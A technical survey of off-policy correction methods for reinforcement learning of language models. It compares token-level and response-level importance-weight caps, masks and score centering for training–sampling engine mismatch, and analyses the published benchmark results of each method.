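"No limit" means that, to any practical precision, no possible trainer probability would trigger the rule. DPPO and KPop allow enormous ratios on rare tokens because even a large ratio there moves little probability. CIS never gives a token a weight above 3.3, which also bounds the noise. A theorem in the paper bounds the total error of CIS accordingly, but as Yu and colleagues say, any finite cap has a similar bound, so the theorem is not a reason to prefer this cap.

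CIS has no lower limit. On the mixture-of-experts model after training, tokens with a ratio above 1 accounted for 99.96 per cent of the variance of the weights, so a lower limit would have removed almost no noise.

For most of the tokens it truncates, CIS barely changes the weight, for example from 1.03 to 1.023. In training, 83 per cent of the truncated tokens had a trainer probability of at least 0.9, compared with 25 per cent under a cap of 2, but the other 17 per cent accounted for more than half of the weight that CIS removed. The practical difference from a cap of 2 is probably that CIS introduces less bias on improbable tokens. For $p$ below 0.3, its bias was less than half as large. The overall bias, measured on the untrained model's gradients with respect to the logits, was 0.0064 for CIS and 0.0078 for the fixed cap.

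### The comparison on three mixture-of-experts models

Yu and colleagues trained three mixture-of-experts models on GSM8K's 7,473 grade-school problems, limiting responses to 1,024 tokens. They ran each method with three random seeds and tested the final models on five mathematics benchmarks, including GSM8K's test set. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers and its standard deviation over the seeds. The KPop runs used the corrected arithmetic, and the FP16 runs changed the number format in both engines instead of reweighting.

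| Method | Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 28.93 | 35.21 | 67.84 |
| No correction | 30.99 ± 0.22 | 35.83 ± 1.08 | 68.26 ± 0.27 |
| Full token ratio | 32.48 ± 1.21 | 35.47 ± 0.34 | 68.72 ± 0.30 |
| TIS, cap 2 | 31.40 ± 2.47 | 36.02 ± 0.51 | 69.14 ± 0.30 |
| IcePop | 34.18 ± 0.55 | 36.73 ± 0.73 | 68.99 ± 0.51 |
| KPop | 33.50 ± 1.04 | 36.22 ± 0.74 | 69.06 ± 0.29 |
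| Response-level truncation | 32.28 ± 0.86 | 35.95 ± 0.20 | 68.99 ± 0.61 |
| Response-level masking | 31.15 ± 0.67 | 36.10 ± 0.71 | 68.68 ± 0.15 |
| GSPO | 28.90 ± 1.25 | 36.47 ± 0.43 | 69.23 ± 0.16 |
| FP16 | 31.02 ± 0.39 | 36.07 ± 0.61 | 68.53 ± 0.31 |
| CIS | 34.78 ± 0.25 | 37.16 ± 0.73 | 69.88 ± 0.55 |

CIS has the highest average on all three models. On the first model, it clearly beats no correction and has a much smaller spread than TIS. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the best and worst trained models are only 1.6 points apart. Qwen3-30B-A3B solved 95 per cent of GSM8K's test problems before training, so it had little left to learn from this dataset.

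CIS leads IcePop by 0.60, 0.43 and 0.89 points, or roughly 0.7 to 2.1 times the standard error of the difference. None of these differences is convincing on its own, but all three favor CIS, which is some evidence of a real advantage. Outside mathematics, Yu and colleagues tested the first model on knowledge and programming, where CIS scored 56.79 and IcePop 56.60, a difference well within the variation between seeds.

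Tuning may also have contributed. Yu and colleagues chose $\lambda$ from a small grid on Qwen1.5-MoE and gave the other methods their default settings. With the other positive values of $\lambda$, CIS scored between 32.53 and 34.08 on that model, above the uncorrected run but below IcePop. The two remaining models are a fairer test of CIS, because $\lambda$ stayed fixed for them.

The comparison doesn't include a fixed cap of 3 or 5. CIS allows improbable tokens weights of up to 3.3 and IcePop allows up to 5, and both beat the fixed cap of 2 on two of the three models. Perhaps 2 was too low for these tokens, and a higher fixed cap would have done as well as one that depends on confidence.

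Stale tokens made up less than 1 per cent of the data, so the experiment tests correction of numerical mismatch fairly cleanly. But training lasted only 87 steps, on easy problems with short answers. Many of the collapses that motivated these methods occurred after hundreds of steps, on responses ten or twenty times as long.

### How truncation itself can ruin training

In the stability test on 1,460 problems, Qi and colleagues added a cap of 3 to the unmasked policy gradient and to a variant of PPO that clips on recomputed probabilities. Both methods collapsed earlier and reached much lower rewards than they had without the cap. Qi and colleagues suspect that the cap biases the gradient against improbable tokens, whose ratios are the most volatile.

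This result does not transfer directly to TIS, because the cap in this test covered both the mismatch ratio and changes from learning over four gradient steps. The uncapped methods also collapsed, but later. In Yu and colleagues' comparison, TIS scored below the full ratio on one model and above it on two.

A cap close to 1 is another matter. Yu and colleagues tried several variants on Qwen1.5-MoE, again with three seeds:

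| Variant | Average score |
|---|---|
| CIS | 34.78 ± 0.25 |
| CIS, minimum of 0.1 for $1-p$ | 32.17 ± 1.28 |
| CIS, no minimum for $1-p$ | 29.02 ± 1.43 |
| Fixed cap at 2 | 31.40 ± 2.47 |
| Fixed cap at 1.13 | 8.88 ± 9.24 |
| Fixed cap at 1 | 8.75 ± 7.44 |
| CIS, small weights raised | 6.01 ± 0.50 |

The untrained model scored 28.93, so training with the last three variants destroyed abilities it already had. With the cap at 1.13, accuracy on GSM8K itself fell from 55.5 to 15.0 per cent and varied widely between seeds. That cap truncated 4.3 per cent of tokens, about as many as the 3.8 per cent truncated by CIS. Yu and colleagues conclude that which tokens are truncated matters more than how many, and that truncating low-confidence tokens causes the harm.

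That explanation is incomplete, because the capped weights are at least as accurate on every token as no weights at all, yet the uncorrected run scored 30.99. The capped weight is exact for any ratio up to 1.13, and for a larger ratio, such as 3, a weight of 1.13 is closer to the correct weight than a weight of 1. The direction of the errors may matter. Equal weights give some tokens too much weight and others too little, while a low cap can only give too little, and always to tokens that the trainer assigns a higher probability than the sampler does.

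The uncorrected run may also have differed in more than its weights, because it skipped the pass in which the trainer rescores the responses. If PPO's ratio then had the sampler's probability in its denominator, the run used the bypass form, which already includes the mismatch ratio.

The variant with raised weights kept every token's weight at or above $(1+p)/2$, which corresponds to $e^\varepsilon\ge\tfrac12$. For a token with a probability of 0.99 in the sampler and 0.01 in the trainer, it raises the weight from 0.0101 to 0.505, 50 times its correct value. IcePop sets the same weight to zero, an error of only 0.0101. The score of 6.01 is therefore strong evidence against raising small weights, but not against masking them. IcePop masks them and came second on this model.

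## The case for correcting or rejecting whole responses

The caps and masks described so far act on one token at a time and leave the rest of its response in the batch. The argument for acting on the whole response is that a bad token also affects the tokens around it. Suppose the 200th token of a 1,000-token response has a probability of 0.9 in the sampler and 0.001 in the trainer, and every other token has the same probability in both. The exact weight of the response is about 1/900. IcePop drops the 200th token and keeps the other 999 at full weight. The last 800 follow a prefix that the trainer would almost never generate, and the reward for the full response sets the advantage of all 999.

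In *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Li and colleagues argue that if any token violates the limit on divergence, the whole response becomes unreliable evidence about the trainer's expected reward, so the trainer should exclude all of it. Masking only that token changes which terms enter the update but leaves the gap between the two policies unchanged. An experiment mentioned earlier, from *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?*, supports their argument. Masking extremely improbable tokens did not prevent a collapse, but masking the tokens that followed did.

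The argument is stronger for small ratios than for large ones. In the example, dropping the response gives it a weight of 0, which is close to the exact weight of 1/900. If the two probabilities were swapped, the exact weight would be 900, and rejection would remove a response that should outweigh hundreds of others. In that case, rejection reduces noise but adds bias, as a token mask does, and it discards 1,000 tokens instead of one.

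### Four failed tool-use runs

Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) at ByteDance turned to whole-response weights after four GRPO runs collapsed. They were training Qwen3-14B-Base to reason over several turns with tools. Each step used 1,024 responses, 16 for each of 64 prompts, and the runs made either one or four updates per batch. In every run, the gradient norm suddenly exploded after a period of learning, and the standard fixes did not help. Because even the runs with one update per batch failed, Liu and colleagues suspected the training software rather than the algorithm and focused on the gap between the two engines.

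According to the summary in *LLM-RL Training Stability* (Lu, 2025), the gap between the trainer's and sampler's probabilities was worst on improbable tokens, where the trainer's could be orders of magnitude lower. Text returned by tools is unlike the model's own writing and leads it to produce more improbable tokens, which would explain why tool use is especially prone to collapse. The gap also depended heavily on the type of graphics chip. The KL divergence between the engines was 0.0005 to 0.001 on H20s, 0.001 to 0.01 on L20s, and 0.01 to 1 on A100s. A run that collapsed on L20s could become stable immediately when resumed from a checkpoint on H20s. This is good evidence that numerical differences contributed to the collapse, because the code and saved weights stayed the same, although changing the chip alters the trainer's arithmetic as well as the sampler's.

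As a remedy, Liu and colleagues weighted every token of a response by the product $w=p(y)/q(y)$, with a limit $C$:

$$\text{response-level TIS: }\min(w,\,C),\qquad \text{response-level MIS: }\begin{cases}w & \text{if } w\le C,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

According to Lu, masking worked better than capping. It stabilised training, and the model went on to exceed its best performance before the collapse. Liu and colleagues have since revised their post to limit its claims to the runs that support them and to correct several derivations and readings of figures. The preference for masking is therefore best treated as a finding about their tool-use experiments. The company Cognition has nevertheless adopted response-level masking, using it to train SWE-grep, a code-search model.

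Li gives typical limits of 2 to 10. As a rule of thumb, Li suggests a cap, which uses every response, for clean data with moderate mismatch, and a mask for severe mismatch, when the responses with the largest weights are mostly garbage.

In the earlier example with $\chi^2=0.001$ and 4,096 tokens, both forms lose much of the correction. If the log-ratios are independent, about 9 per cent of responses have a weight above 2, but those responses should carry 75 per cent of the total weight.

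| Rule | Mean weight (correct: 1) | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| Full product | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| Cap at 2 | 0.43 | 0.32 |
| Mask above 2 | 0.25 | 0.30 |

Both limits make the estimate far less noisy, but the result is still not close to the exact one. verl's documentation describes the capped form as unbiased, but only the full product is. Li and Liu (2025) more accurately describe the capped form as a better balance between bias and variance. Since the two forms have nearly the same effective sample size here, the choice between them depends mainly on whether the responses with large weights are trustworthy.

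### Length and the geometric mean

A limit on the product rejects long responses more readily than short ones. Li calls this the "length trap" and illustrates it with a trainer that gives each token about 1.1 times the sampler's probability. The product is 2.6 after 10 tokens and about 13,780 after 100, so a typical limit keeps the short response and rejects the long one. The model then learns mostly from short answers, even if the long ones are just as good step by step.

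Long responses are a real problem for this approach, but usually because the product of their token ratios becomes too small rather than too large. For tokens drawn from the sampler, the ratio averages exactly 1 and its logarithm averages less than 0, so the product usually shrinks as the response gets longer. An upper limit alone rejects few very long responses, although most of those it keeps have weights near zero. Using both an upper and a lower limit, as verl's rejection rule does, rejects nearly all very long responses.

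*Geometric masking* applies the limits to the geometric mean of the token ratios instead. It keeps a response if

$$C_{\text{low}}\ \le\ \Big(\prod_{t=1}^{T}\rho_t\Big)^{1/T}\ \le\ C_{\text{high}}.$$

Li gives 0.999 to 1.001 as a typical range for the geometric mean, which is used only to accept or reject responses. Accepted responses enter the update either without weights or with capped token weights. As *a geometric view of off-policy sequence masking* (2026) explains, a response of 100 tokens and one of 2,000 tokens get the same score if their average log-ratios are equal.

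But their average log-ratios will not usually be equal, because an average over 100 tokens varies more than an average over 2,000. The table gives the share of responses that each rule would keep if the log-ratios were independent and normally distributed, again with $\chi^2=0.001$:

| Response length | Product between 0.5 and 2 | Geometric mean between 0.999 and 1.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 97% | 25% |
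| 1,000 tokens | 46% | 62% |
| 4,096 tokens | 16% | 84% |
| 16,384 tokens | 2% | 98% |

Geometric masking replaces a strong bias against long responses with a strong bias against short ones. It can also keep responses that are very far off-policy by the exact standard. At 16,384 tokens, a geometric mean ratio of 0.999 means the response is 13 million times less probable under the trainer than under the sampler. Because the rule limits only the average disagreement per token, we should not treat it as response-level MIS with the length problem removed.

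It has still been useful in practice. Liu and colleagues report that it fixed a crash in a Megatron training run, and verl has included it since version 0.6.0.

### DeepSeek's rule for negative responses

DeepSeek adopted a one-sided version for its model DeepSeek-V3.2 in 2025. The rule drops a response only if its advantage is negative and it has diverged too far:

$$M(y)=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } A<0 \ \text{ and } \ \dfrac1T\displaystyle\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\frac{q(y_t\mid h_t)}{p_\theta(y_t\mid h_t)}>\delta,\\[2mm] 1 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

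The second condition holds exactly when the geometric mean of $p_\theta/q$ is below $e^{-\delta}$, as *a geometric view of off-policy sequence masking* shows. With $\delta=0.1$, for example, the rule drops a wrong answer if the trainer assigns its tokens, on geometric average, less than 90.5 per cent of the probability the sampler assigned them.

DeepSeek takes $q$ directly from the inference engine, so the average includes both the mismatch and the staleness, and a single threshold limits their combined size. With $\chi^2=0.001$, the mismatch part averages only about 0.0005, so almost only staleness or severe engine faults would push the average past a threshold of 0.1. DeepSeek also keeps PPO's clip on the update ratio.

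DeepSeek exempts responses with positive advantage because, it argues, a model learns most from its own mistakes, whereas highly off-policy negative examples can mislead or destabilise it. The direction of the update supports this. When a response is already much less probable under the trainer than under the sampler, a negative advantage lowers its probability further and widens the gap, while a positive advantage narrows it.

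DeepSeek-V3.2's success is weak evidence that the mask works by itself because, as Lu notes, DeepSeek also made the trainer reuse the sampler's choice of experts and its restricted set of tokens. Swift offers the mask as an option but leaves it off by default.

### Trust Region Masking

Li and colleagues approach rejection through *trust region* theory, which guarantees that an update improves the expected reward as long as the new policy stays close enough to the one that produced the data. The guarantee depends on a bound on the error of the surrogate objective. The classical bound described earlier is 1,677 for 4,096 tokens and a largest per-token KL divergence of $\delta=0.0001$.

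Their tighter bounds come from a better estimate of how far the prefixes drift apart. The classical argument adds up total variation distances, so the estimate grows in proportion to the number of tokens. KL divergences also add up, to at most $(t-1)\delta$ before token $t$, but Pinsker's inequality then limits the total variation distance to the square root of half that sum. The estimate now grows only with the square root of the position, and the bound becomes

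$$2\delta\,\big(\sqrt1+\sqrt2+\dots+\sqrt{T-1}\big)\ \le\ \frac43\,T^{3/2}\delta\ \approx\ 35.$$

A different route uses the fact that the distributions of prefixes cannot be further apart than the distributions of whole responses. Let $D$ be the total variation distance between the latter. Then the error is at most $4T\varepsilon D$, which for $\varepsilon=0.005$ and $D=0.05$ gives

$$4\times4096\times0.005\times0.05\approx4.1.$$

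Li and colleagues describe the drop in the bound from 1,677 to 4.1 as a 409-fold improvement, but the two numbers are based on different values of $\varepsilon$. The first is based on 0.0071, the largest value that the KL limit allows, and the second on 0.005. With the same $\varepsilon$ for both, the bound falls about 205-fold, from 1,677 to 8.2 at 0.0071 or from 839 to 4.1 at 0.005.

More importantly, the new bound of 4.1 is still above the largest possible reward, which is 1. Li and colleagues call the classical bound vacuous for that reason, and by the same standard the new bound is also vacuous at this length. With the same $\varepsilon$ and $D$, it falls to 1 only when responses are as short as 1,000 tokens. Another bound uses the average distance at each position instead of the largest. If the average were a tenth of the largest, this bound would be about 2.5 in the same example.

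All the bounds depend on the largest per-token divergence, which a small average does not control. A prefix that occurs once in a million responses, with a divergence of 1, adds only a millionth to the average. The method that Li and colleagues derive from this, *Trust Region Masking* (TRM), therefore computes the KL divergence $D_t$ at every position of a response and keeps the response only if

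$$\max_t D_t\ \le\ \delta.$$

An alternative criterion limits the average of $D_t$. The trainer divides the gradient by the full batch size, so each rejected response contributes zero and shrinks the update.

The exact calculation requires the sampler's probabilities for the whole vocabulary at each position. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens and two bytes per entry, that is about 1.2 gigabytes for a single response of 4,096 tokens. When this is too much data, Li and colleagues recommend two statistics that require only the ratio $\rho$ of the sampled token. For the average, they use $\rho-1-\log\rho$, which is never negative and has the KL divergence as its mean. For the maximum, they use $\tfrac12(\log\rho)^2$ because it gives the same value for $\rho$ and $1/\rho$. For example, it equals 23 for ratios of both 900 and 1/900, whereas the first statistic equals 892 and 5.8, respectively.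 The formal guarantee does not cover either statistic.

Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base on mathematics with GRPO, using vLLM for sampling and FSDP for training. They tracked accuracy on AIME 2025 and the gap between the two engines' average log-probabilities for a response. PPO's clip increased this gap and lowered accuracy compared with token weights alone. TRM kept the gap bounded while accuracy improved steadily, whether the threshold was 0.05 on the maximum or 0.001 on the average. When they doubled the thresholds to 0.1 and 0.002, each failed on its own, but training was stable when a response had to satisfy both.

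Li and colleagues conclude that the maximum catches outliers while the average limits accumulated drift. This is plausible, but requiring both criteria rejects more responses than either does alone, and that stricter filtering might be enough to explain the success. The theory does not explain it either. For a maximum of 0.05, the bound that gave 8.2 is 183 at 4,096 tokens, even if the divergence between whole responses stays as small as before.

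The paper acknowledges that masking cannot provide the guarantee. The bound holds if the per-token divergence stays within $\delta$ at every prefix the sampler can reach, in which case no response violates the criterion and the mask removes nothing. If some responses violate it, the bound no longer applies, and the masked objective may differ greatly from the full one even when the mask rejects very few responses. A large ratio often triggers rejection, so the rejected responses can account for much of the total weight.

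Li and colleagues use the mask only to make the gradient less noisy and to check, from its acceptance rate, whether the condition is plausible. They recommend keeping that rate above 70 per cent. This is a lenient test, since strictly speaking a single rejection refutes the condition.

They also prove a guarantee that does not need this condition, by subtracting the rejection rate from the predicted gain. If 30 per cent of responses are rejected, the guarantee applies only if the masked objective predicts an increase in average reward of more than 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. A single update rarely raises average reward by close to that much.

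The maximum criterion also has a length bias, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. If each token has a probability $\pi$ of exceeding the threshold, the mask keeps a response of $T$ tokens with probability $(1-\pi)^T$. For a $\pi$ of one in 10,000, it keeps 99 per cent of 100-token responses, 66 per cent at 4,096 tokens and 19 per cent at 16,384. Li and colleagues suggest averaging $|\rho_t-1|$ over the response instead, and accepting the response if the average is below a threshold between 0.03 and 0.10. This favours long responses, though only mildly in their view, because averages over long responses vary less.

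### Token ratios that cancel

Averages can hide large disagreements if they keep the sign of each log-ratio. As Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *CARM*, point out, a token ratio of 10 and one of 0.1 have a geometric mean of 1, so geometric masking would accept a response made up entirely of such pairs. Their method, *cancellation-aware response masking* (CARM), takes absolute values before averaging and keeps a response if

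$$\exp\Big(\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}|\log\rho_t|\Big)\ \le\ \tau.$$

This rule limits how many bad tokens an accepted response can contain. A token whose ratio lies outside the range from 0.8 to 1.28 contributes at least $\log(1/0.8)=0.223$ to the sum. With $\tau=1.02$, the average must not exceed $\log1.02=0.0198$, so at most 8.9 per cent of the tokens can have ratios outside that range. The limit is lower when those ratios are more extreme.

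Zhang and colleagues tested how often cancellation matters by applying both rules to the same 1,024 responses from Qwen3.5-4B, with a threshold of 1.02 for CARM and 1.005 for the geometric mean. The rules agreed on 828 responses, accepting 160 and rejecting 668. Of the rest, 195 passed only the geometric rule and one passed only CARM. In one of the 195, which had 8,619 tokens, the average absolute log-ratio was almost ten times the size of the signed average, and no single token accounted for the gap.

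Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that cancellation does not make the importance weight wrong, because if the ratios of a response multiply to 1, then 1 is its exact weight. But in their 8,619-token example, the geometric rule gave a score of 1.0025, which corresponds to a product of about two billion or its reciprocal. Dividing the log-product by the length hid more of the discrepancy than cancellation did.

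Zhang and colleagues compared the masks by training two Qwen3.5 models on mathematics and one of them on programming, with three random seeds. All runs kept PPO's clip. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers on four benchmarks for each subject:

| Mask | Mathematics, 4B model | Mathematics, 9B model | Programming, 9B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.69 | 64.13 | 58.44 |
| IcePop (token) | 36.91 | 57.90 | 65.43 |
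| TRM (response, maximum) | 54.80 | 66.92 | 61.52 |
| Geometric mean (response) | 61.59 | 67.29 | 65.28 |
| CARM (response) | 63.45 | 70.42 | 68.31 |

All three response-level masks beat no mask in every column. On the smaller model, most of the improvement came from rejecting responses at all, since the geometric mean added 18 points and taking absolute values added another 2. CARM's lead on that model did not hold on every benchmark. It tied with the geometric mean on AIME 2025 and was slightly behind on AIME 2026. On the larger model, CARM led on every benchmark.

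IcePop lowered accuracy on mathematics by 6 to 7 points but was the second-best method on programming. These results are hard to reconcile. A method that had simply failed to control the mismatch would probably have done badly on both.

### Soft weights on whole responses

A mask treats a response just inside the limit completely differently from one just outside it. *VESPO* replaces the threshold with a smooth function of the product $w$, without dividing by length. The derivation looks for a distribution $Q$ over responses that stays close to the sampler's distribution $q$, leans towards responses the trainer prefers, and does not let large weights dominate:

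$$\min_Q\ D_{\text{KL}}(Q\,\|\,q)-\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_Q[\log w]\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \mathbb{E}_Q[w]\le C.$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $\log(Q/q)=\alpha\log w-\lambda w+\text{constant}$, where $\lambda$ enforces the constraint. Responses drawn from $q$ therefore need a weight proportional to $w^{\alpha}e^{-\lambda w}$. With $\alpha=1$ and $\lambda=0$ this is the exact importance weight. *VESPO* rescales the function so that an on-policy response has weight 1:

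$$\phi(w)=w^{c_1}e^{c_2(1-w)}.$$

The experiments used $c_1=2$ and $c_2=3$ for positive advantages, and 3 and 2 for negative ones. These choices take the function a long way from the exact weight:

| Exact weight $w$ | VESPO weight, positive advantage | VESPO weight, negative advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 1.12 | 0.34 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 1.08 |
| 5 | 0.0002 | 0.04 |

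A rewarded response that has become twice as probable gets a fifth of the normal weight, and a penalised response that has become half as probable gets a third. Like PPO's clip on tokens, but more smoothly, this weighting stops pushing a response once its probability has moved far enough in the intended direction. Unlike the clip, it also limits the weight of responses whose probability has moved the wrong way. No weight exceeds 1.24, so no single response can dominate an update. The paper proves a bound on the variance, but that maximum alone keeps the average squared weight below 1.6.

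*VESPO* uses the full product, so it has the same length bias. In the example with $\chi^2=0.001$, the median response of 4,096 tokens has an exact weight of 0.13. The function turns this into 0.23 for a positive advantage and 0.012 for a negative one. At 16,384 tokens, the median response gets a weight of about two millionths even when its advantage is positive.

The main tests trained three models on mathematics, with eight successive updates per sampled batch. On the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, VESPO averaged 70.0 per cent on four benchmarks, compared with 59.1 for GSPO and 57.0 for GRPO. On the dense Qwen3-8B-Base, it scored 60.9, level with SAPO, a method that reshapes token ratios smoothly. On a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, it led GRPO by 1.5 points. The scores come from the checkpoint with the highest average accuracy in each run, so they don't show how long each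 method sustained its peak. However, the paper reports stable training with up to 64 updates per batch. With so many updates, the weights mostly corrected for staleness, so these results are only indirect evidence about numerical mismatch.

### What rejected responses would have taught

In the CARM experiments, discarding data did not slow learning. CARM and the geometric mask rejected between 52 and 56 per cent of responses on average and still improved accuracy. TRM rejected more and improved accuracy less. Across thresholds, neither stricter nor looser filtering was consistently better. The rejected responses evidently did more harm than good, although some may have been useful.

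Part of the explanation may be that CARM divides the loss by the number of tokens it keeps, so rejecting half the batch does not shrink the update as it would with TRM. The main drawback is the computation wasted on generating the rejected responses. If sampling takes 70 per cent of training time, as in the 32-billion-parameter experiment with TIS, rejecting 54 per cent of responses wastes more than a third of total training time.

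Rejection rates this high may also depend on the sampler's precision. CARM's threshold of 1.02 corresponds to an average gap of 0.02 nats per token. Li, Zhou and Lan measured a gap of about that size with an 8-bit sampler, so CARM could reject many responses from such a sampler even without any staleness.

Which responses a mask removes can matter more than how many. Zhang and colleagues tested DeepSeek's idea of sparing positive responses by applying CARM's score and threshold only to negative ones. On three years of AIME mathematics problems, the 9-billion-parameter model scored 60.28 per cent with this rule, 75.63 with the ordinary rule and 70.42 with no mask, so masking only negative responses was worse than masking nothing. On LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, the corresponding scores were 42.22, 50.58 and 38.46.

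A likely reason is that one-sided masking unbalances the group. In the earlier GRPO example, two right answers had an advantage of $+1.73$ each and six wrong ones had $-0.58$ each, which sum to zero. Dropping three wrong answers leaves a surplus of about $+1.7$, which pulls the trainer towards the sampler's old distribution regardless of what the answers contain. At CARM's strict threshold, the surplus would be large in many groups. DeepSeek's rule would create a much smaller surplus with a threshold that rarely applies. The experiment is therefore evidence against combining one-sided masking with strict filtering, and weaker evidence against DeepSeek's use of it.

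Masks based on a response's average or maximum disagreement may also be more likely to remove responses in which the model was uncertain. *Taming the Tail* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) proves that the largest possible gap between the engines' log-probabilities for a token is proportional to $1-p$, the same factor as in the identity behind CIS, so it is widest for improbable tokens. A response that tries an unusual approach contains more of these tokens, so it can exceed CARM's or TRM's threshold even if the engines' underlying errors are no larger than usual. If such responses are also the ones that solve the hardest problems, the mask removes especially valuable training examples. Accuracy on standard benchmarks might not reveal this loss.

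The advantage of response-level rules also seems to depend on the task. Yu and colleagues compared methods on grade-school problems with answers of at most 1,024 tokens, and neither capping nor masking whole responses beat IcePop on any of three models. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments on harder mathematics, all the response-level masks beat IcePop by at least 9 points. The answers in those experiments were often much longer, which lets prefix errors build up more. Zhang and colleagues' masks also covered staleness, which hardly arose in the grade-school runs.

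A mask that works for hundreds of steps may still fail in a longer run. *Beyond Precision* (2026), by a team that overlaps with TRM's, warns that methods that mask or clip extreme samples are fundamentally flawed and can even cause collapse in extended training. It reports that the size of the mismatch depends on where the model is in weight space, so a threshold that works early in training may not work later.

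## The case for subtracting the bias instead of reweighting

Caps, masks and rejection rules all change how much weight a token or a response gets. Marek and Ryabinin (2026), in *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, propose leaving those weights unchanged. They attribute most of the instability under mismatch to the drift, the part of the expected update that depends on rewards only through their mean. Their method, *score centering*, computes the drift at every prefix and subtracts it.

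### Drift and signal

At a fixed prefix, let $s_v$ be the score of token $v$ and let $\bar s=\sum_v q_v s_v$ be the average score of the tokens that the sampler draws. The mean of a product equals the product of the means plus the covariance, so the expected update at this prefix is

$$\mathbb{E}_q[R\,s]=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_q[R]\;\bar s}_{\text{drift}}+\underbrace{\operatorname{Cov}_q(R,\,s)}_{\text{signal}}.$$

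Only the covariance depends on which tokens led to which rewards.

The direction of the drift can be found by differentiating with respect to the logits. Raising the logit of token $u$ changes $\log p_v$ at a rate of $1-p_u$ if $v=u$ and $-p_u$ otherwise. The average of this rate over the sampler's draws is $q_u-p_u$, so $\bar s=q-p$ with respect to the logits. In the earlier two-token example, with $p=(0.6,\,0.4)$ and $q=(0.5,\,0.5)$, $\bar s$ is $(-0.1,\,0.1)$, so a constant reward of 1 moves the trainer towards the sampler. Supervised fine-tuning on the sampler's text would take the same step because, as Li, Zhou and Lan note, $\bar s$ is the direction that reduces the Kullback–Leibler divergence from $q$ to $p$ fastest.

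### Why the error compounds

Fine-tuning on another model's text is usually stable because the trainer can converge to a fixed target. In reinforcement learning, the target moves because the sampler keeps receiving the trainer's updated weights.

Suppose that quantisation always lowers the log-odds of the first token by 0.405, enough to turn a probability of 0.6 into 0.5, and that every response earns 1. If the sampler's probability for that token stays at 0.5, the trainer's settles at 0.5. If the sampler instead receives the new weights after every update, its probability is already 0.4 when the trainer's reaches 0.5. With a step size of 1, the trainer's probability falls to 0.10 after about 40 updates and keeps falling, although both tokens always earn the same reward.

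The example depends on an offset that always has the same sign. Rounding errors that changed sign from one update to the next would mostly cancel, so the loop describes a quantised sampler better than it describes one that only adds numbers in a different order.

Marek and Ryabinin looked for this loop using a sampler whose weights were slightly perturbed. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. Without sampler updates, training was stable only with rewards of 1 and 0. When they refreshed the sampler from the trainer, however, those rewards were the least stable and group-centered rewards the most stable. This reversal fits the drift account well, because rewards of 1 and 0 have a positive mean, so they always pull the trainer towards the sampler.

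Group-centered rewards reduce the drift without removing it. Take two prefixes from the same prompt, one leading to a right answer 80 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent, with a group mean of 0.5 and an average score of $-0.1$ at both. With raw rewards the drift is $-0.08$ at the first prefix and $-0.02$ at the second. With centered rewards it is $-0.03$ and $+0.03$. These two cancel only if both prefixes push the same weights in the same direction, which different text generally does not do. Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, derive the general form of the remainder. With a group-mean baseline and token weights, it is

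$$\operatorname{Cov}_q\Big(R,\ \sum_t\bar s(h_t)\Big),$$

where $\bar s(h_t)$ is now the average weighted score at prefix $h_t$. It is zero if that average is zero at every prefix, and generally nonzero otherwise.

### What importance weights do to the drift

Exact token weights cancel the drift at every prefix, because $\sum_v q_v\,(p_v/q_v)\,s_v=\sum_v p_v s_v=0$. Because a cap at $C$ gives too little weight to tokens with $p_v>Cq_v$, it leaves an average weighted score of

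$$-\sum_{v:\,p_v>Cq_v}(p_v-Cq_v)\,s_v.$$

For the earlier token with $p=0.30$ and $q=0.05$, the drift under a constant reward of 1 is $-0.25$ without weights and $-0.14$ with weights capped at 2. So the cap leaves more than half of the drift at this prefix, and the remaining drift is still towards the sampler.

Even exact weights don't remove the drift if the sampler can't draw every token. In the earlier *top-p* example, both surviving tokens have a ratio of 0.8, so exact weighting shrinks the drift by a fifth and keeps its sign, as *A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR* (2026) shows for truncated samplers in general. Renormalising the trainer's probabilities over the surviving tokens removes the drift and gives exactly the centered score. DeepSeek makes the trainer reuse the sampler's restricted set of tokens, which is therefore score centering for this fault.

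Han and Hu advise against centering when weights apply to whole responses, because the average weighted score of a response is then a single vector for each prompt, and advantages that sum to zero over the group cancel it. Their argument is correct, but it covers only a constant added to all rewards for the prompt. It does not show that response-level caps and masks are free of drift at individual prefixes. The uncorrected policy gradient has that drift, and it is the response-level formula with every weight set to 1.

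### Centering the score

Score centering replaces $s_v$ with $s_v-\bar s$. The centered score averages zero under the sampler, so the drift disappears and the expected update is $\operatorname{Cov}_q(R,s)$. The on-policy update is the same covariance taken under $p$. In the two-token example with a single weight, the scores of $0.4$ and $-0.6$ become $0.5$ and $-0.5$:

| Rule | Both tokens earn 1 (correct: 0) | Only the first (correct: 0.24) | Only the second (correct: −0.24) |
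|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | −0.10 | 0.20 | −0.30 |
| Score centering | 0 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| Exact ratio | 0 | 0.24 | −0.24 |

Subtracting $q-p$ changes the derivative for the drawn token's logit from $1-p$ to $1-q$, which is what the sampler would compute. Centering therefore backpropagates the sampler's on-policy logit gradient through the trainer's network. A small error remains because this isn't exactly the gradient the trainer needs, but it is close if the sampler is a lightly quantised copy of the trainer.

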